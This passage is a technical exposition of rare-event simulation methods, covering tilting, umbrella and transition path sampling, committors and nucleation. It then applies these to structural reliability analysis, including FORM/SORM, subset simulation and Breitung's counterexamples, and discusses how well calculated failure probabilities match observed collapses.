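A constant pulling force adds an energy proportional to length, so the hairpin experiment was also an example of exponential tilting, with weights exp(ks) for some constant k. The only number to choose is k. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (Guyader and Touchette, 2021) gives conditions under which a single tilt is enough. It works if the rate function is convex and the event is a convex set, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points. The right k then makes the most likely point of the event typical. As the system size n grows, the number of draws needed for a fixed relative error grows more slowly than exponentially, instead of exponentially as with plain sampling.

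The event "at least 30 of 1,000 independent parts fail" meets both conditions, but "fewer than 2 or more than 30 fail" does not, because it excludes the counts from 2 to 30.

Tilting also has trouble when the rate function has a hump, as in the cold-spell example. As k increases, the typical value jumps from one side of the hump to the other, and no tilt makes the values in between typical. Umbrella sampling can hold the system near one of those values with a penalty that rises steeply on both sides of it. This is useful for studying freezing, because the clusters that determine whether a liquid freezes are at the top of such a hump.

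For processes that unfold in time, the efficient tilt changes the motion at every step and can be hard to find. Ferré and Touchette (2019), in *Adaptive sampling of large deviations*, give an algorithm that learns this tilt while following a single trajectory. They tested it on simple models of diffusing particles.

### Transition path sampling

Penalties distort a system's motion, so umbrella sampling doesn't directly show how a rare change happens. Transition path sampling keeps the true dynamics and draws whole trajectories instead of states. Zhu, Trizio and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning*, describe its usual move, called shooting. To study freezing, for instance, the simulator begins with one trajectory that runs from liquid to crystal, perhaps from a simulation with an artificial push. The procedure is then:

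1. Pick a moment on the trajectory at random and slightly change the state at that moment, for example by altering the particles' velocities.
2. Run the microscopic law forwards and backwards from there, which gives a new trajectory.
3. Reject the new trajectory if it doesn't connect liquid to crystal. Otherwise, accept it with a probability that keeps the sampling exact.
4. After a rejection, count the old trajectory again.

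The acceptance probability depends on how the simulator picks the moment. If trajectories vary in length and the simulator is equally likely to pick any moment on a trajectory, it is less likely to pick a particular moment on a longer one. To compensate, it accepts a new trajectory that is longer than the old one with probability equal to the old length divided by the new length.

Acceptance rules are easy to get wrong. In *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling*, Falkner and Coretti (2024) found that two published variants needed different acceptance rules. They derived rules that account for the dependence between successive starting moments in some variants. A simulation with a faulty rule still produces genuine trajectories from liquid to crystal, but in the wrong proportions.

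As *An Always-Accepting Algorithm for Transition Path Sampling* (2026) notes, the method does not require a score. It only needs a way to recognise the starting region and the event, so it is easy to transfer to other sequences. Dorman and colleagues cut and regrow text in the same way. However, the basic method samples successful trajectories without giving the probability of success, so calculating rates requires extensions. Each new trajectory also resembles the one before, so if there are several routes to the event, the simulation may stay on the route it started with. *An Always-Accepting Algorithm for Transition Path Sampling* addresses part of this problem by keeping every trajectory and correcting its weight afterwards, which makes switching routes easier.

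### The ideal score

The best score for a change of this kind is the committor, the probability that a trajectory from a given state reaches the event before returning to the starting region. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre note in *Approximating committor functions* (2026) that using the committor gives the smallest statistical error in both importance sampling and splitting.

A random walk shows why. Suppose a walker on the whole numbers from 0 to 20 steps up with probability ¼ and down with probability ¾. The event is reaching 20 before 0, starting from 1. Let χ(i) be the committor at position i. It satisfies

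χ(i) = ¼ χ(i+1) + ¾ χ(i−1), with χ(0) = 0 and χ(20) = 1

The solution is χ(i) = (3ⁱ − 1)/(3²⁰ − 1), so the probability of the event is χ(1) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose we multiply the probability of each step from i to j by χ(j)/χ(i). By the equation above, the new probabilities still add up to 1. The walker can no longer step to 0, and except near the bottom it climbs with a probability of about ¾. To correct for the change, we multiply each path's weight by χ(i)/χ(j) at every step. The intermediate values cancel, leaving χ(1)/χ(20) = χ(1). Every path therefore gives exactly the right answer, so one path is enough.

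Building this guide requires χ, but χ(1) is the probability we wanted to estimate. Pigeon and colleagues show that estimating the committor at a single state by launching trajectories takes on the order of 1/χ attempts, as many as plain sampling needs to produce the event. The committor also solves a differential equation, but for a molecule the equation has three dimensions per atom, too many for standard numerical methods. Exact formulas exist only for a few simple systems, according to *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026).

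As with the biased coins, an approximate guide still gives the right answer but needs more draws. Splitting works with an even rougher guide because it uses the score only to rank states, so the walker's position works as well as χ.

Researchers therefore look for substitutes that are easier to compute. Pigeon and colleagues alternate between using an estimated committor to find successful trajectories and using those trajectories to improve the estimate. They tested this on two-dimensional problems. *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one* (2026) presents a method that trains faster because it does not learn the exact committor, and it still samples well. Large deviations theory supplies another substitute for systems with weak noise. *String Method for Generalized Gradient Flows* (Grafke, 2019) computes the most likely path between two stable states, and simulators can use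 progress along this path as a score.

### Cluster size as the answer: classical nucleation theory

Classical nucleation theory describes a forming crystal by its size alone. It treats the crystal as a sphere of radius r with a sharp surface. Let γ be the energy cost per unit of surface, and g the free energy that the material gains per unit of volume by crystallising. (Free energy is minus the logarithm of probability, up to a constant and in thermal units.) The cost of forming the sphere is

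ΔG(r) = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g

The surface term dominates when the crystal is small, so small crystals tend to dissolve. The free energy needed to form a crystal peaks at r = 2γ/g, where it equals 16πγ³/(3g²). Crystals with a larger radius tend to grow. The predicted nucleation rate is a prefactor multiplied by exp(−ΔG\*), where ΔG\* is the peak free energy in thermal units.

The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. Because ΔG\* grows as the cube of γ, a 10% error in γ changes a barrier of 40 thermal units by about 13, and the rate by a factor of around half a million. The theory also assumes that a cluster of perhaps a hundred particles has the same surface and interior properties as a large crystal.

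Using cluster size as a score is much safer. The simulator biases a run towards larger clusters, but the full law still determines their shape, surface and internal structure, so umbrella sampling can find the barrier without assuming a value for γ. If size is a mediocre score, the run takes longer.

Such simulations have been hard to reconcile with experiments, even for the simplest material, hard-sphere colloids. These are tiny beads suspended in a liquid, and ideally their only interaction is that they cannot overlap. According to *Colloidal Hard Spheres* (2023), the simulated nucleation rate rises by 15 orders of magnitude as the beads go from filling 52% of the volume to filling 55%, while the rate measured in experiments rises by five at most. The simulated and measured rates agree fairly well in dense suspensions but differ by more than ten orders of magnitude in less dense ones, where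 nucleation is slow.

The sampling methods probably don't explain the gap between simulation and experiment. *Entropy-Driven Phase Transitions in Colloidal Systems* (2012) compares direct simulation, umbrella sampling and a form of splitting with the experiments. At a volume fraction of about 52%, umbrella sampling and splitting have errors of two to three orders of magnitude, too small to account for the gap. In *Hard sphere crystal nucleation rates* (2022), Wöhler and Schilling ran direct simulations with about a million beads each, at densities where crystals form often enough to observe. In one set, 219 of 500 runs crystallised. The researchers' rates agreed with those from the earlier simulations.

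Wöhler and Schilling attribute the discrepancy to how experimenters interpret their data. In the simulations, a growing crystal keeps producing new regions with different orientations. Light-scattering experiments infer the number of crystals from the size of the uniformly oriented regions, so they may count one crystal many times. When Wöhler and Schilling calculated the rate at which such regions form, it matched the experimental rate. *Heterogeneous versus homogeneous crystal nucleation in hard spheres* (2021) proposes instead that many of the crystals in the experiments formed on the container walls.

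Uncertainty about density could also matter. The rate rises by 15 orders of magnitude over three percentage points of volume fraction, or about five orders per point, so an error of two points would shift it by around ten orders. But a constant error in density could not explain why the simulated curve is steeper than the measured one.

In *The Free-Energy Barrier of Precritical Nuclei in Hard Spheres is Consistent with Predictions* (2025), Kürten, Castagnède and colleagues avoided some of these problems by watching individual beads through a microscope. They matched the density to within 0.25 percentage points and counted clusters too small to keep growing. In the less dense suspensions, the free energies of these clusters agreed with simulation. In the two densest, the measured and simulated values differed by about one thermal unit, or a factor of 2.7 in probability. This is good evidence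 that the simulations are accurate for the lower part of the barrier. Clusters at the top of the barrier were too rare to measure, so the experiment did not test the full nucleation rate.

Whichever explanation is right, reweighting could not have removed the discrepancy, because it corrects only for the penalties that the simulator added. It can't correct a wrong density, a missing container wall or a miscounted crystal.

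### How much the score has to capture

A poor score can make the estimate inaccurate even when the law and the conditions are right. Lee, Santana-Gijzen and Weare (2026) prove in *Sampling with collective variables* that a version of umbrella sampling reaches a given relative accuracy with a manageable amount of computation, including for rare events. Their key assumption is that the score captures every slow direction of motion, so that everything else settles into equilibrium quickly when the simulator holds the score fixed. The proof also requires the probability to change gradually enough along the score for neighbouring windows to overlap.

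That assumption draws on an understanding of the system. Lee and colleagues describe the score as a weak form of "advice", because it gives the directions in which the system moves slowly but not the location of the likely states. Without any advice, some distributions with just two main regions take exponentially long to sample.

The computation required rises exponentially with the number of scores, which limits how many a simulation can use. With ten windows along each score, six scores require a million windows. Zhu and colleagues observe that each score based on physical intuition usually accounts for only a few aspects of the motion, so researchers can easily overlook an important aspect.

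Suppose two routes lead to an event, with barriers of 20 and 12 thermal units, and the score measures progress along both without distinguishing them. If every window starts on the harder route, and switching routes takes longer than the runs last, the joined windows give a probability of about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. The true value is about e⁻¹², or 6 × 10⁻⁶, almost 3,000 times higher. *Combine Umbrella Sampling with Integrated Tempering Method* (2013) calls the obstacle between such routes a "hidden barrier". The windows can still overlap well along the score and have small error bars, because each one samples the harder route thoroughly.

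Some hidden barriers leave signs. *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* (2022) lists slow drift in the estimates and runs that get stuck at one score for a long time. By contrast, a run that crosses many times between the stable states suggests that the score captures the main slow motions. Researchers can also check for hidden barriers by starting the windows from both ends of the transition and comparing the results.

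Once researchers have found the missing variable, they can add it. *ThermoLIB* (2026) gives an example in which the hidden variable is the difference between two coordination numbers, which count an atom's neighbours. The software combines new windows along both variables with the original ones, so the earlier work isn't wasted. But if a run never leaves its first route, it may show neither drift nor sticking.

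### A missed region, worked through

The same problem can happen with a single variable and independent draws. Let u follow a standard normal distribution, and suppose a system fails if u > 4 or u < −3.5. An analyst who knows only about the failures above 4 draws from N(4, 1), the normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. This is the standard normal tilted by exp(4u), so each draw gets the correcting weight exp(8 − 4u).

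About half of 10,000 draws exceed 4. The estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a reported standard error of 2%. The true probability is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, about eight times the estimate, because the estimate misses failures below −3.5, which contribute 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

A draw from N(4, 1) falls below −3.5 with probability 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so about one run of 10,000 draws in three billion would contain such a draw. Its weight would be at least e²², about 3.6 billion, and it would push the estimated probability above 350,000. Importance sampling is still correct on average because these huge estimates balance all the runs that come out too low. The true standard error of a 10,000-draw estimate is about 25, but the analyst gets 7 × 10⁻⁷ because the draws used to calculate it include none of the enormous weights.

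No statistical test on these draws could reveal the mistake. If the system failed only above 4, the analyst would almost certainly see the same draws, failures and weights, and the estimate would be right.

The usual diagnostics have the same limitation. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how many equally weighted draws a weighted sample is equivalent to. It is about 1,800 for the failing draws, which looks adequate, but typically only around ten for all 10,000 draws. Their average weight, which should be 1, is typically near one half. The figures for all the draws show that the sample covers the original distribution poorly. But they would be the same if the system failed only above 4, so the analyst can't tell from them whether failures lie in the part that the sample missed.

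Overlap between windows is no better as a test of coverage. Windows from 0 to 5 would join perfectly but miss every failure below −3.5, while windows from −5 to 5 would cover both failure regions.

Starting from several points helps more. If one Metropolis walk starts at 5 and another at −5, and both reject any move out of the failure region, they will settle in different places and reveal that there are two regions. The analyst can then draw from both sides. This table compares several choices, each with 10,000 draws:

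| Draws from | Typical estimate | Relative standard error reported |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), the original distribution | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 60% |
| N(4, 1) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2% |
| N(−3.5, 1) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2% |
| half from N(4, 1), half from N(−3.5, 1) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3% |
| normal with mean 0, standard deviation 4 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% |

Centring the draws on −3.5, the most likely failure, still misses the failures above 4, but these make up only 12% of the total. The wide distribution in the last row samples both regions even if the analyst doesn't know there are two. Widening the distribution works badly with many variables, though. If the system had 99 other normal inputs and the analyst widened them all in the same way, the mean squared weight would grow by a factor of about 10⁴⁵.

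Ordinary sampling is a useful check in this example. In 20,000 draws from the original distribution, the analyst would expect 0.6 failures if the estimate from N(4, 1) were right, but would see about five. If the true failure probability were near 10⁻⁹, those draws would almost certainly contain no failures. The analyst would then have to search for the second region or know the system well enough to expect it.

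## Structural reliability: the most likely way to fail

Structural engineers usually start by searching for the most likely combination of inputs at which a structure fails, then estimate the failure probability from that point. If most of the failure probability lies around one such point, a few dozen runs of the model can replace millions.

### The limit state and the reliability index

An engineer describes a structure by its random inputs x, such as loads, dimensions and material strengths, and by a limit-state function g(x). This function is positive if the structure holds, falls as failure approaches, and is zero or negative if the structure fails. The failure probability is the probability that g(x) ≤ 0.

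Computing g once can mean running a detailed mechanical simulation. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (Šehić and Karamehmedović, 2020) calculates that if each run took a minute, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁴ to within 10% by plain Monte Carlo would take about 700 days. Evaluating g on a grid is no better, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) notes that engineering problems often have about a thousand inputs, for instance when a load varies over time.

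The engineer first converts the inputs to independent standard normal variables. An input x with cumulative distribution function F becomes u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, an input at its 99th percentile becomes 2.33, whatever its original distribution. Dependent inputs need a more elaborate conversion, based on their joint distribution or an approximation of it built from their separate distributions and correlations.

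After this conversion, the probability density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2) in every direction, so the most likely failure point is the one closest to the origin. Engineers call it the design point, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index β. The first-order reliability method estimates the failure probability as Φ(−β).

This is exact if the boundary between safety and failure is flat. Since the density is the same in all directions, we can rotate the axes until the design point lies on the first one. Failure then means that a single standard normal variable exceeds β.

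More distant failures add little probability because the density falls so fast. A flat boundary at distance 4 cuts off a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, while one at distance 5 cuts off 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times less. This is the contraction principle from large deviations theory, with r²/2 as the rate function and the design point as the dominating point.

To find the design point, a program computes g and its slopes at a starting point, moves to the closest point where a straight-line approximation of g reaches zero, and repeats. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI*, tested such a program, written by ChatGPT, on a curved limit state with two correlated inputs. It took six iterations, or about twenty evaluations of g, and estimated a failure probability of 3.07 × 10⁻³. Ten million Monte Carlo draws gave 2.87 × 10⁻³.

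### Strength against load

Suppose a part has a normally distributed strength with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and carries a normally distributed load with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. It fails if the load exceeds the strength, so g = strength − load. With u₁ = strength − 10 and u₂ = load − 5, this becomes

g = 5 + u₁ − u₂

The boundary g = 0 is a straight line at distance 5/√2 from the origin. So β ≈ 3.54, and the failure probability is Φ(−3.54), or about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴.

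At the design point, strength and load are both 7.5, each 2.5 standard deviations from its mean. The part could also fail under an average load if its strength fell to 5, but the probability density at that point is about 500 times lower. The design point therefore shows both how the part is likely to fail and how often.

Raising both standard deviations by 20% lowers the reliability index to 2.95 and raises the failure probability to 1.6 × 10⁻³, eight times its previous value. An error of this size is easy to make, since a standard deviation estimated from thirteen measurements of a normal quantity has a standard error of about 20%. Safer designs are even more sensitive to such errors. If the mean strength is 13, the same change raises the failure probability from 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of about 160.

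The failure probability also depends on the shape of the distribution. Engineers often describe the largest load in a year by a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks only exponentially. If the load in the original example has a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as before, the failure probability is 2.1 × 10⁻³, ten times the normal result. An engineer could not tell from the calculation of β that the distribution was wrong, let alone that the model had left out a cause of failure.

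### Curvature and several design points

The second-order reliability method corrects for a curved boundary. Let κᵢ be the curvatures of the boundary at the design point, counted as positive where it bends away from the origin. For large β,

P(failure) ≈ Φ(−β) × the product of 1/√(1 + βκᵢ) over all i

If the boundary bends away from the origin, the failure region is smaller than the flat approximation assumes, so the correction lowers the estimate.

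For example, suppose a system with two inputs fails when |u₁u₂| ≥ 12. Its four design points, one in each quadrant, are all at distance √24 ≈ 4.90. Adding their first-order estimates gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. The curvature at each is 1/β, so the second-order correction divides the total by √2, giving 1.36 × 10⁻⁶. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, obtained 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ from 10⁸ plain Monte Carlo draws. The second-order method works well here if the engineer finds all four points. With only one, the estimate would be 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. A search for the design point stops at the first one it reaches, so the engineer has to repeat it from different starting points and can't be sure of having found them all.

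### When there are many inputs

Small curvatures add up when there are many inputs. Suppose a system with 1,000 inputs has its design point at distance 4, and the boundary bends away from the origin with a curvature of 0.0025 in each of the other 999 directions. The boundary looks almost flat in any one direction. The first-order estimate of the failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the second-order estimate is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. If the boundary is a parabola, the true probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁸.

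Both methods go wrong because they approximate the boundary near the design point, where few failures happen. A random draw of 1,000 standard normal inputs typically lies about 32 units from the origin. Failing draws are therefore far from a design point at distance 4, and the boundary near them has curved further away from the approximation. The design point still shows which direction leads to failure, but its distance from the origin no longer determines the probability of failure.

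Engineers disagree about what follows from this. Karl Breitung, who developed the second-order formula, accepts that its accuracy falls as the number of inputs grows. But Breitung, in *MCMC Enhanced FORM Estimates and Subset Simulation* (2020), argues that this calls for better approximations and does not make design points irrelevant. He also disputes an example by Katafygiotis and Zuev in which a system with 1,000 inputs fails when

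u₁ + 0.025(u₂² + … + u₁₀₀₀²) < 20.27

Breitung points out that they named the wrong design point. The origin satisfies the inequality, so the closest failure point is the origin itself.

He is right about the definition, but the example still counts against the first-order method. The sum of squares contributes about 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the probability of failure is only about 7 × 10⁻⁴. Yet the system fails at the origin, where the density is highest, and the boundary is about 20 units away, so a first-order estimate would make failure almost certain.

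### Subset simulation as engineers run it

Subset simulation is splitting with the limit-state function g as the score, and it needs neither a design point nor slopes. Au and Beck introduced it to structural engineering in 2001, for problems such as tall buildings in earthquakes. A typical run has 500 samples at each level. The 50 with the lowest values of g become seeds, and the next threshold is set just above those values. From each seed, the program runs a Markov chain (a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before) of ten states, including the seed, which brings the population back to 500. At each step, the program proposes a small change to every input and accepts or rejects each change separately according to the normal density. It then rejects the whole step if the new value of g is above the threshold. The run ends when at least 50 of the 500 samples have failed.

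Accepting changes one input at a time lets the chains keep reaching new points when there are many inputs. A standard Metropolis step changes all the inputs together, so with 1,000 inputs, the step would almost certainly be rejected unless it were tiny.

Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016), in *Bayesian subset simulation*, calculate that ordinary subset simulation needs about 29,700 evaluations of g to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ with 10% accuracy if the chains quickly become independent of their starting points, compared with 10⁸ for plain Monte Carlo.

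Šehić and Karamehmedović explain that the method also requires the shape of the region below each threshold to approach that of the final failure region continuously. Otherwise, the samples may move in the wrong direction.

### Breitung's counterexample

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, built a simple case in which this happens. The system has two standard normal inputs and two ways of failing:

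- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ if u₁ ≤ 3.5, and 4 − u₁ if u₁ > 3.5
- g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ if u₂ ≤ 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ if u₂ > 2

The limit-state function g is the smaller of g₁ and g₂, so the system fails if u₁ > 4 or u₂ > 5. The first kind of failure has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the second 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so about 99% of failures are of the first kind.

However, g₁ falls slowly until u₁ reaches 3.5 and then drops quickly. A brittle part might behave like this, showing little sign of damage until it is close to breaking. g₂ falls quickly at first and then levels off, as it might for a part that gives way early and then stiffens. At moderate distances from the origin, the values of g therefore make u₂ look much more dangerous than u₁.

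We can calculate where perfectly accurate thresholds would lie:

| Probability of reaching the threshold | Region below the threshold | Share of that probability from u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | u₁ > 1.65 or u₂ > 1.62 | 49% |
| 0.01 | u₁ > 3.73 or u₂ > 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.001 | u₁ > 3.81 or u₂ > 3.11 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | u₁ > 3.89 or u₂ > 3.89 | 50% |
| 0.000032 (failure) | u₁ > 4 or u₂ > 5 | 99% |

The estimate usually goes wrong at the second threshold. On average, only about 0.5 of the 500 samples below the first threshold have u₁ > 3.73, so in most runs all 50 seeds come from the u₂ side. The chains started from these seeds move in small steps and almost never return to the other side, because that would require raising u₁ to nearly 4. Such a run gives an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, when the true probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

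*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) reports 100 runs of the method on this problem, with 500 samples per level. The average estimate was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, fairly close to the truth, but almost no single run gave a useful answer. In 77 runs, no samples reached the neighbourhood of the design point at u₁ = 4, so the other 23 must have averaged about 10⁻⁴, three times too high. A run that happens to keep one seed on the u₁ side gives that side 2% of its population, twice the correct share, and the error carries through to the final estimate.

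Kanjilal and Bect repeated the experiment 10,000 times, keeping a fifth of the samples at each level instead of a tenth. With 500 samples per level, the average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, close to the reference value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.9 times the average, and a typical run was wrong by a factor of about 80. Each run used about 4,500 evaluations of g. Plain Monte Carlo with that many draws would have a relative error of 2.6 by the 1/√(Np) rule, so subset simulation was no more accurate by this measure. Plain Monte Carlo would usually find no failures, so the engineer would at least know that the sample was too small, whereas subset simulation gives a plausible number without that warning.

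### The same failures with a different score

The problem in this example comes from the score, not the failure set. Suppose we keep the failure set but replace the score with the smaller of 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂. The system still fails exactly when u₁ > 4 or u₂ > 5, but now u₁ accounts for about 90% or more of the probability at every threshold. The method then works because the samples move toward the region that contains most of the failure probability.

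Splitting uses the score only for ranking, so applying one increasing function to the whole of g doesn't change the estimate. Rescaling one failure mode relative to another can change it, however. An engineer who combines a stress limit with a displacement limit has to choose how to compare them, and this choice can affect the estimate even though it doesn't affect which structures fail.

Breitung makes the same point with a system that fails if u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4. He reports that subset simulation gives the correct value, about Φ(−4), when the scores for both ways of failing are linear. When he replaces the second score with a logistic curve that crosses zero at the same place, he gets Φ(−5), which is too low by a factor of about 110. The printed formula doesn't seem to produce this error, though. Its logistic curve never rises above ½, so subset simulation would still rank samples near the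 origin by u₂ and move toward the failures at u₂ < −4. A curve about ten times as tall would cause the error.

The first-order method depends only on the boundary g = 0, so the choice of score doesn't affect its answer as long as the search finds the right point. In the piecewise linear example, a standard search from the origin follows the slope of g₁ to u₁ = 8.5, then steps back to the design point at u₁ = 4. Its estimate, 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, is within 1% of the true value. But a search that starts at u₂ = 3 goes straight to u₂ = 5 and gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the same wrong answer as subset simulation.

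A heavy tail can mislead subset simulation in a similar way. Breitung considers a system with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that fails when 1.5x₁² + x₂² exceeds 52. Both inputs look standard normal, but above 3.5 the probability that x₂ exceeds x shrinks only like x^(−6.7). Most failures therefore come from x₂, and the true probability of failure is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. In Breitung's run, the samples moved towards large values of x₁ instead. Failures from large x₁ have a probability of only about 7 × 10⁻⁹, so an estimate based on them would be about 300 times too low. The heavy tail can't be detected from the early samples, because they only cover the range where x₂ looks normal.

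### Replies and repairs

These counterexamples prove that subset simulation can fail badly, but not that it often does. *A benchmark study on intelligent sampling techniques in Monte Carlo simulation* (dos Santos and Beck, 2015) found that the method performed very well on six test problems. Breitung replies that published tests use well-behaved limit-state functions, so success on them doesn't show that the method works on complicated ones. That seems fair, but his own examples are also artificial, and they don't show how common such functions are in real structures. The documentation for the reliability software OpenTURNS (*Subset sampling method*) warns users that counterexamples exist.

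The easiest remedy is to use more samples. Kanjilal and Bect reduced the typical error in the piecewise linear example from a factor of about 80 to a factor of 5 by raising the number of samples per level from 500 to 4,000, using about 29,000 evaluations. But Kinnear and DiazDelaO observe that an engineer who can run g but can't see how it works cannot know in advance how many samples are enough.

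Their own method, branching subset simulation, tries to detect separate routes to failure during the run. It takes pairs of samples and computes g at the midpoint between them. If the midpoint is further from failure than both samples, they probably belong to different routes. The program groups the samples accordingly, divides the input space between the groups and continues separately in each part. For a given number of evaluations, this was more accurate than ordinary subset simulation on Breitung's example. The advantage shrank, but did not disappear, when Kinnear and DiazDelaO added 48 irrelevant inputs. The method still cannot detect a route that none of its early samples follow.

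Kanjilal and Bect instead divide the space into bins by direction from the start. Each bin is a cone of directions from the origin with its own thresholds, so samples in one bin can't crowd out those in another. With two well-chosen bins and 500 samples per level, the typical error in Breitung's example fell from a factor of about 80 to a factor of 3, with only slightly more evaluations. Dividing the space into positive and negative u₁ gave no improvement, because the u₁ failures shared a bin with half of the u₂ failures and the samples again moved towards u₂.

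Choosing the bins therefore takes some knowledge of how the system fails. Kanjilal and Bect expect experts will often have it. Without it, the obvious choice is one bin for each combination of positive and negative inputs, but 20 inputs would require more than a million bins.

Extra bins can also make the estimate worse. In the |u₁u₂| example, subset simulation often misses some of the four failure regions. Breitung found all four in only nine of 50 runs on a version of this problem, and warned that the estimates might be too low. But the regions are symmetrical, so the conditional probabilities are the same in each, and samples from two or three of them can still give the right total. With 500 samples per level, Kanjilal and Bect found every region by using four bins, but this left fewer samples for each region, and the average estimate was 2.12 × 10⁻⁶. Ordinary subset simulation averaged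 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, which is closer to the reference value of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶.

Breitung prefers to start from the design point and correct the first-order estimate by sampling. Let F be the failure region and L the region beyond the flat boundary that the first-order method assumes. The probability of being in both is P(L) × P(F | L), and also P(F) × P(L | F). Since P(L) = Φ(−β),

P(F) = Φ(−β) × P(F | L) / P(L | F)

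One Markov chain samples L to measure how often the samples also fall in F, and another samples F to measure how often they also fall in L. This is a simple case of Bennett's acceptance ratio, which physicists developed to calculate free energies and later extended to many simulations as MBAR. The method corrects for curvature without needing a formula for the curvature. But if the search had stopped at u₂ = 5 in the piecewise linear example, the chain in F would almost never reach u₁ > 4, and the corrected estimate would still be about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

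### What an engineer has to know about the limit state

First- and second-order methods need a limit state with moderate curvature, not too many inputs, and few enough design points for the engineer to find all the important ones. Subset simulation handles curvature and large numbers of inputs better, but its score must rank the routes to failure in much the same order far from failure as close to it. Both approaches take the input distributions as given.

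An engineer can check how well the flat approximation holds by measuring curvature at a known design point or drawing samples around it. A missing design point is harder to notice. Breitung quotes the reliability researcher Rüdiger Rackwitz, who wrote that the hardest part is usually knowing whether several such points exist. For the score, the engineer has to know how each way of failing develops between ordinary conditions and collapse, and can't learn this from samples taken under ordinary conditions.

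No general-purpose algorithm is likely to remove the need for this knowledge. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Reliability Analysis* adapts results from optimisation theory showing that no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible functions. Real structures are not arbitrary functions, so an engineer who knows that a beam can bend, buckle or shear can start a separate search for each failure mode, while an algorithm given only the values of g has to find those modes by searching. Breitung recommends using subset simulation only when some other method can verify the result.

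## What engineers' failure probabilities leave out, and how they are checked

All these methods calculate the probability that a model of a structure fails, so any error in the model carries over into the answer. Yet structural engineering has an excellent safety record, as Melchers notes in *Human Errors and Structural Reliability* (1995). The partial models may explain this, or engineers may have kept structures standing by other means.

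### Notional probabilities

Engineers call a calculated failure probability "notional" because it depends on the chosen model and the available data, and need not match how often real structures fail. In its model code for these calculations, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) warns that a probability is not necessarily a "relative frequency that can be observed in reality". The committee treats probabilities as degrees of belief, which are at best good estimates of frequencies.

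One reason for this caution is that data rarely determine the tail of a distribution. Suppose an engineer has 30 years of records of the largest load each year, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a part breaks at a load of 10. Three common distributions with that mean and standard deviation give very different answers:

| Distribution of the yearly maximum | Probability of exceeding 10 in a year | Average wait |
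|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million years |
| Lognormal | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,300 years |
| Gumbel | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100 years |

Thirty observations would often be too few to distinguish these distributions. Their cumulative probabilities differ by at most about 0.07, while the cumulative curve of 30 observations typically differs from the true curve by up to about 0.15.

When several distributions fit equally well, JCSS's *Annex C* recommends the one that gives the lowest reliability, which here is the Gumbel. JCSS's *Reliability* also calls for standard distribution types unless engineers have tested another type on representative data. This makes different engineers' results comparable but not more accurate.

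### Human error and observed collapses

The calculations also leave out most human error. Ellingwood's *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987) attributes most structural failures to errors in planning, design, construction and use rather than to random variation in loads and materials. In surveys from that period, human error accounted for as much as 75% of failures.

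Engineers exclude these errors on purpose. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024), in its guideline on reliability-based design of geotechnical structures, leaves gross errors to quality control. But these errors can easily account for most of the total failure probability. Suppose an engineer calculates a 50-year failure probability of 10⁻⁵, but one structure in 1,000 contains a gross error that raises it to one in ten. The average probability is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the calculated value. Eliminating all the calculated risk would reduce the total by only 9%.

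We might therefore expect structures to fail more often than the calculations predict. Early comparisons, including one by Melchers in 1976, suggested that they failed several orders of magnitude more often.

More recent figures for buildings, by contrast, show fewer collapses than calculated. Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, compared calculated probabilities from 21 publications with records of collapses. Excluding earthquakes and floods, the median calculated probability was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The observed frequency worldwide was about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a third of that. Similar comparisons for bridges, dams and retaining structures had given a ratio of about two.

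The Joint Research Centre attributes low observed failure rates to "hidden safety". Engineers tend to simplify in the safe direction. They may ignore the extra strength that steel gains as it stretches, or size a whole structure for its most heavily loaded section. A calculation also usually covers one way that one member can fail, and the rest of the structure may survive losing that member.

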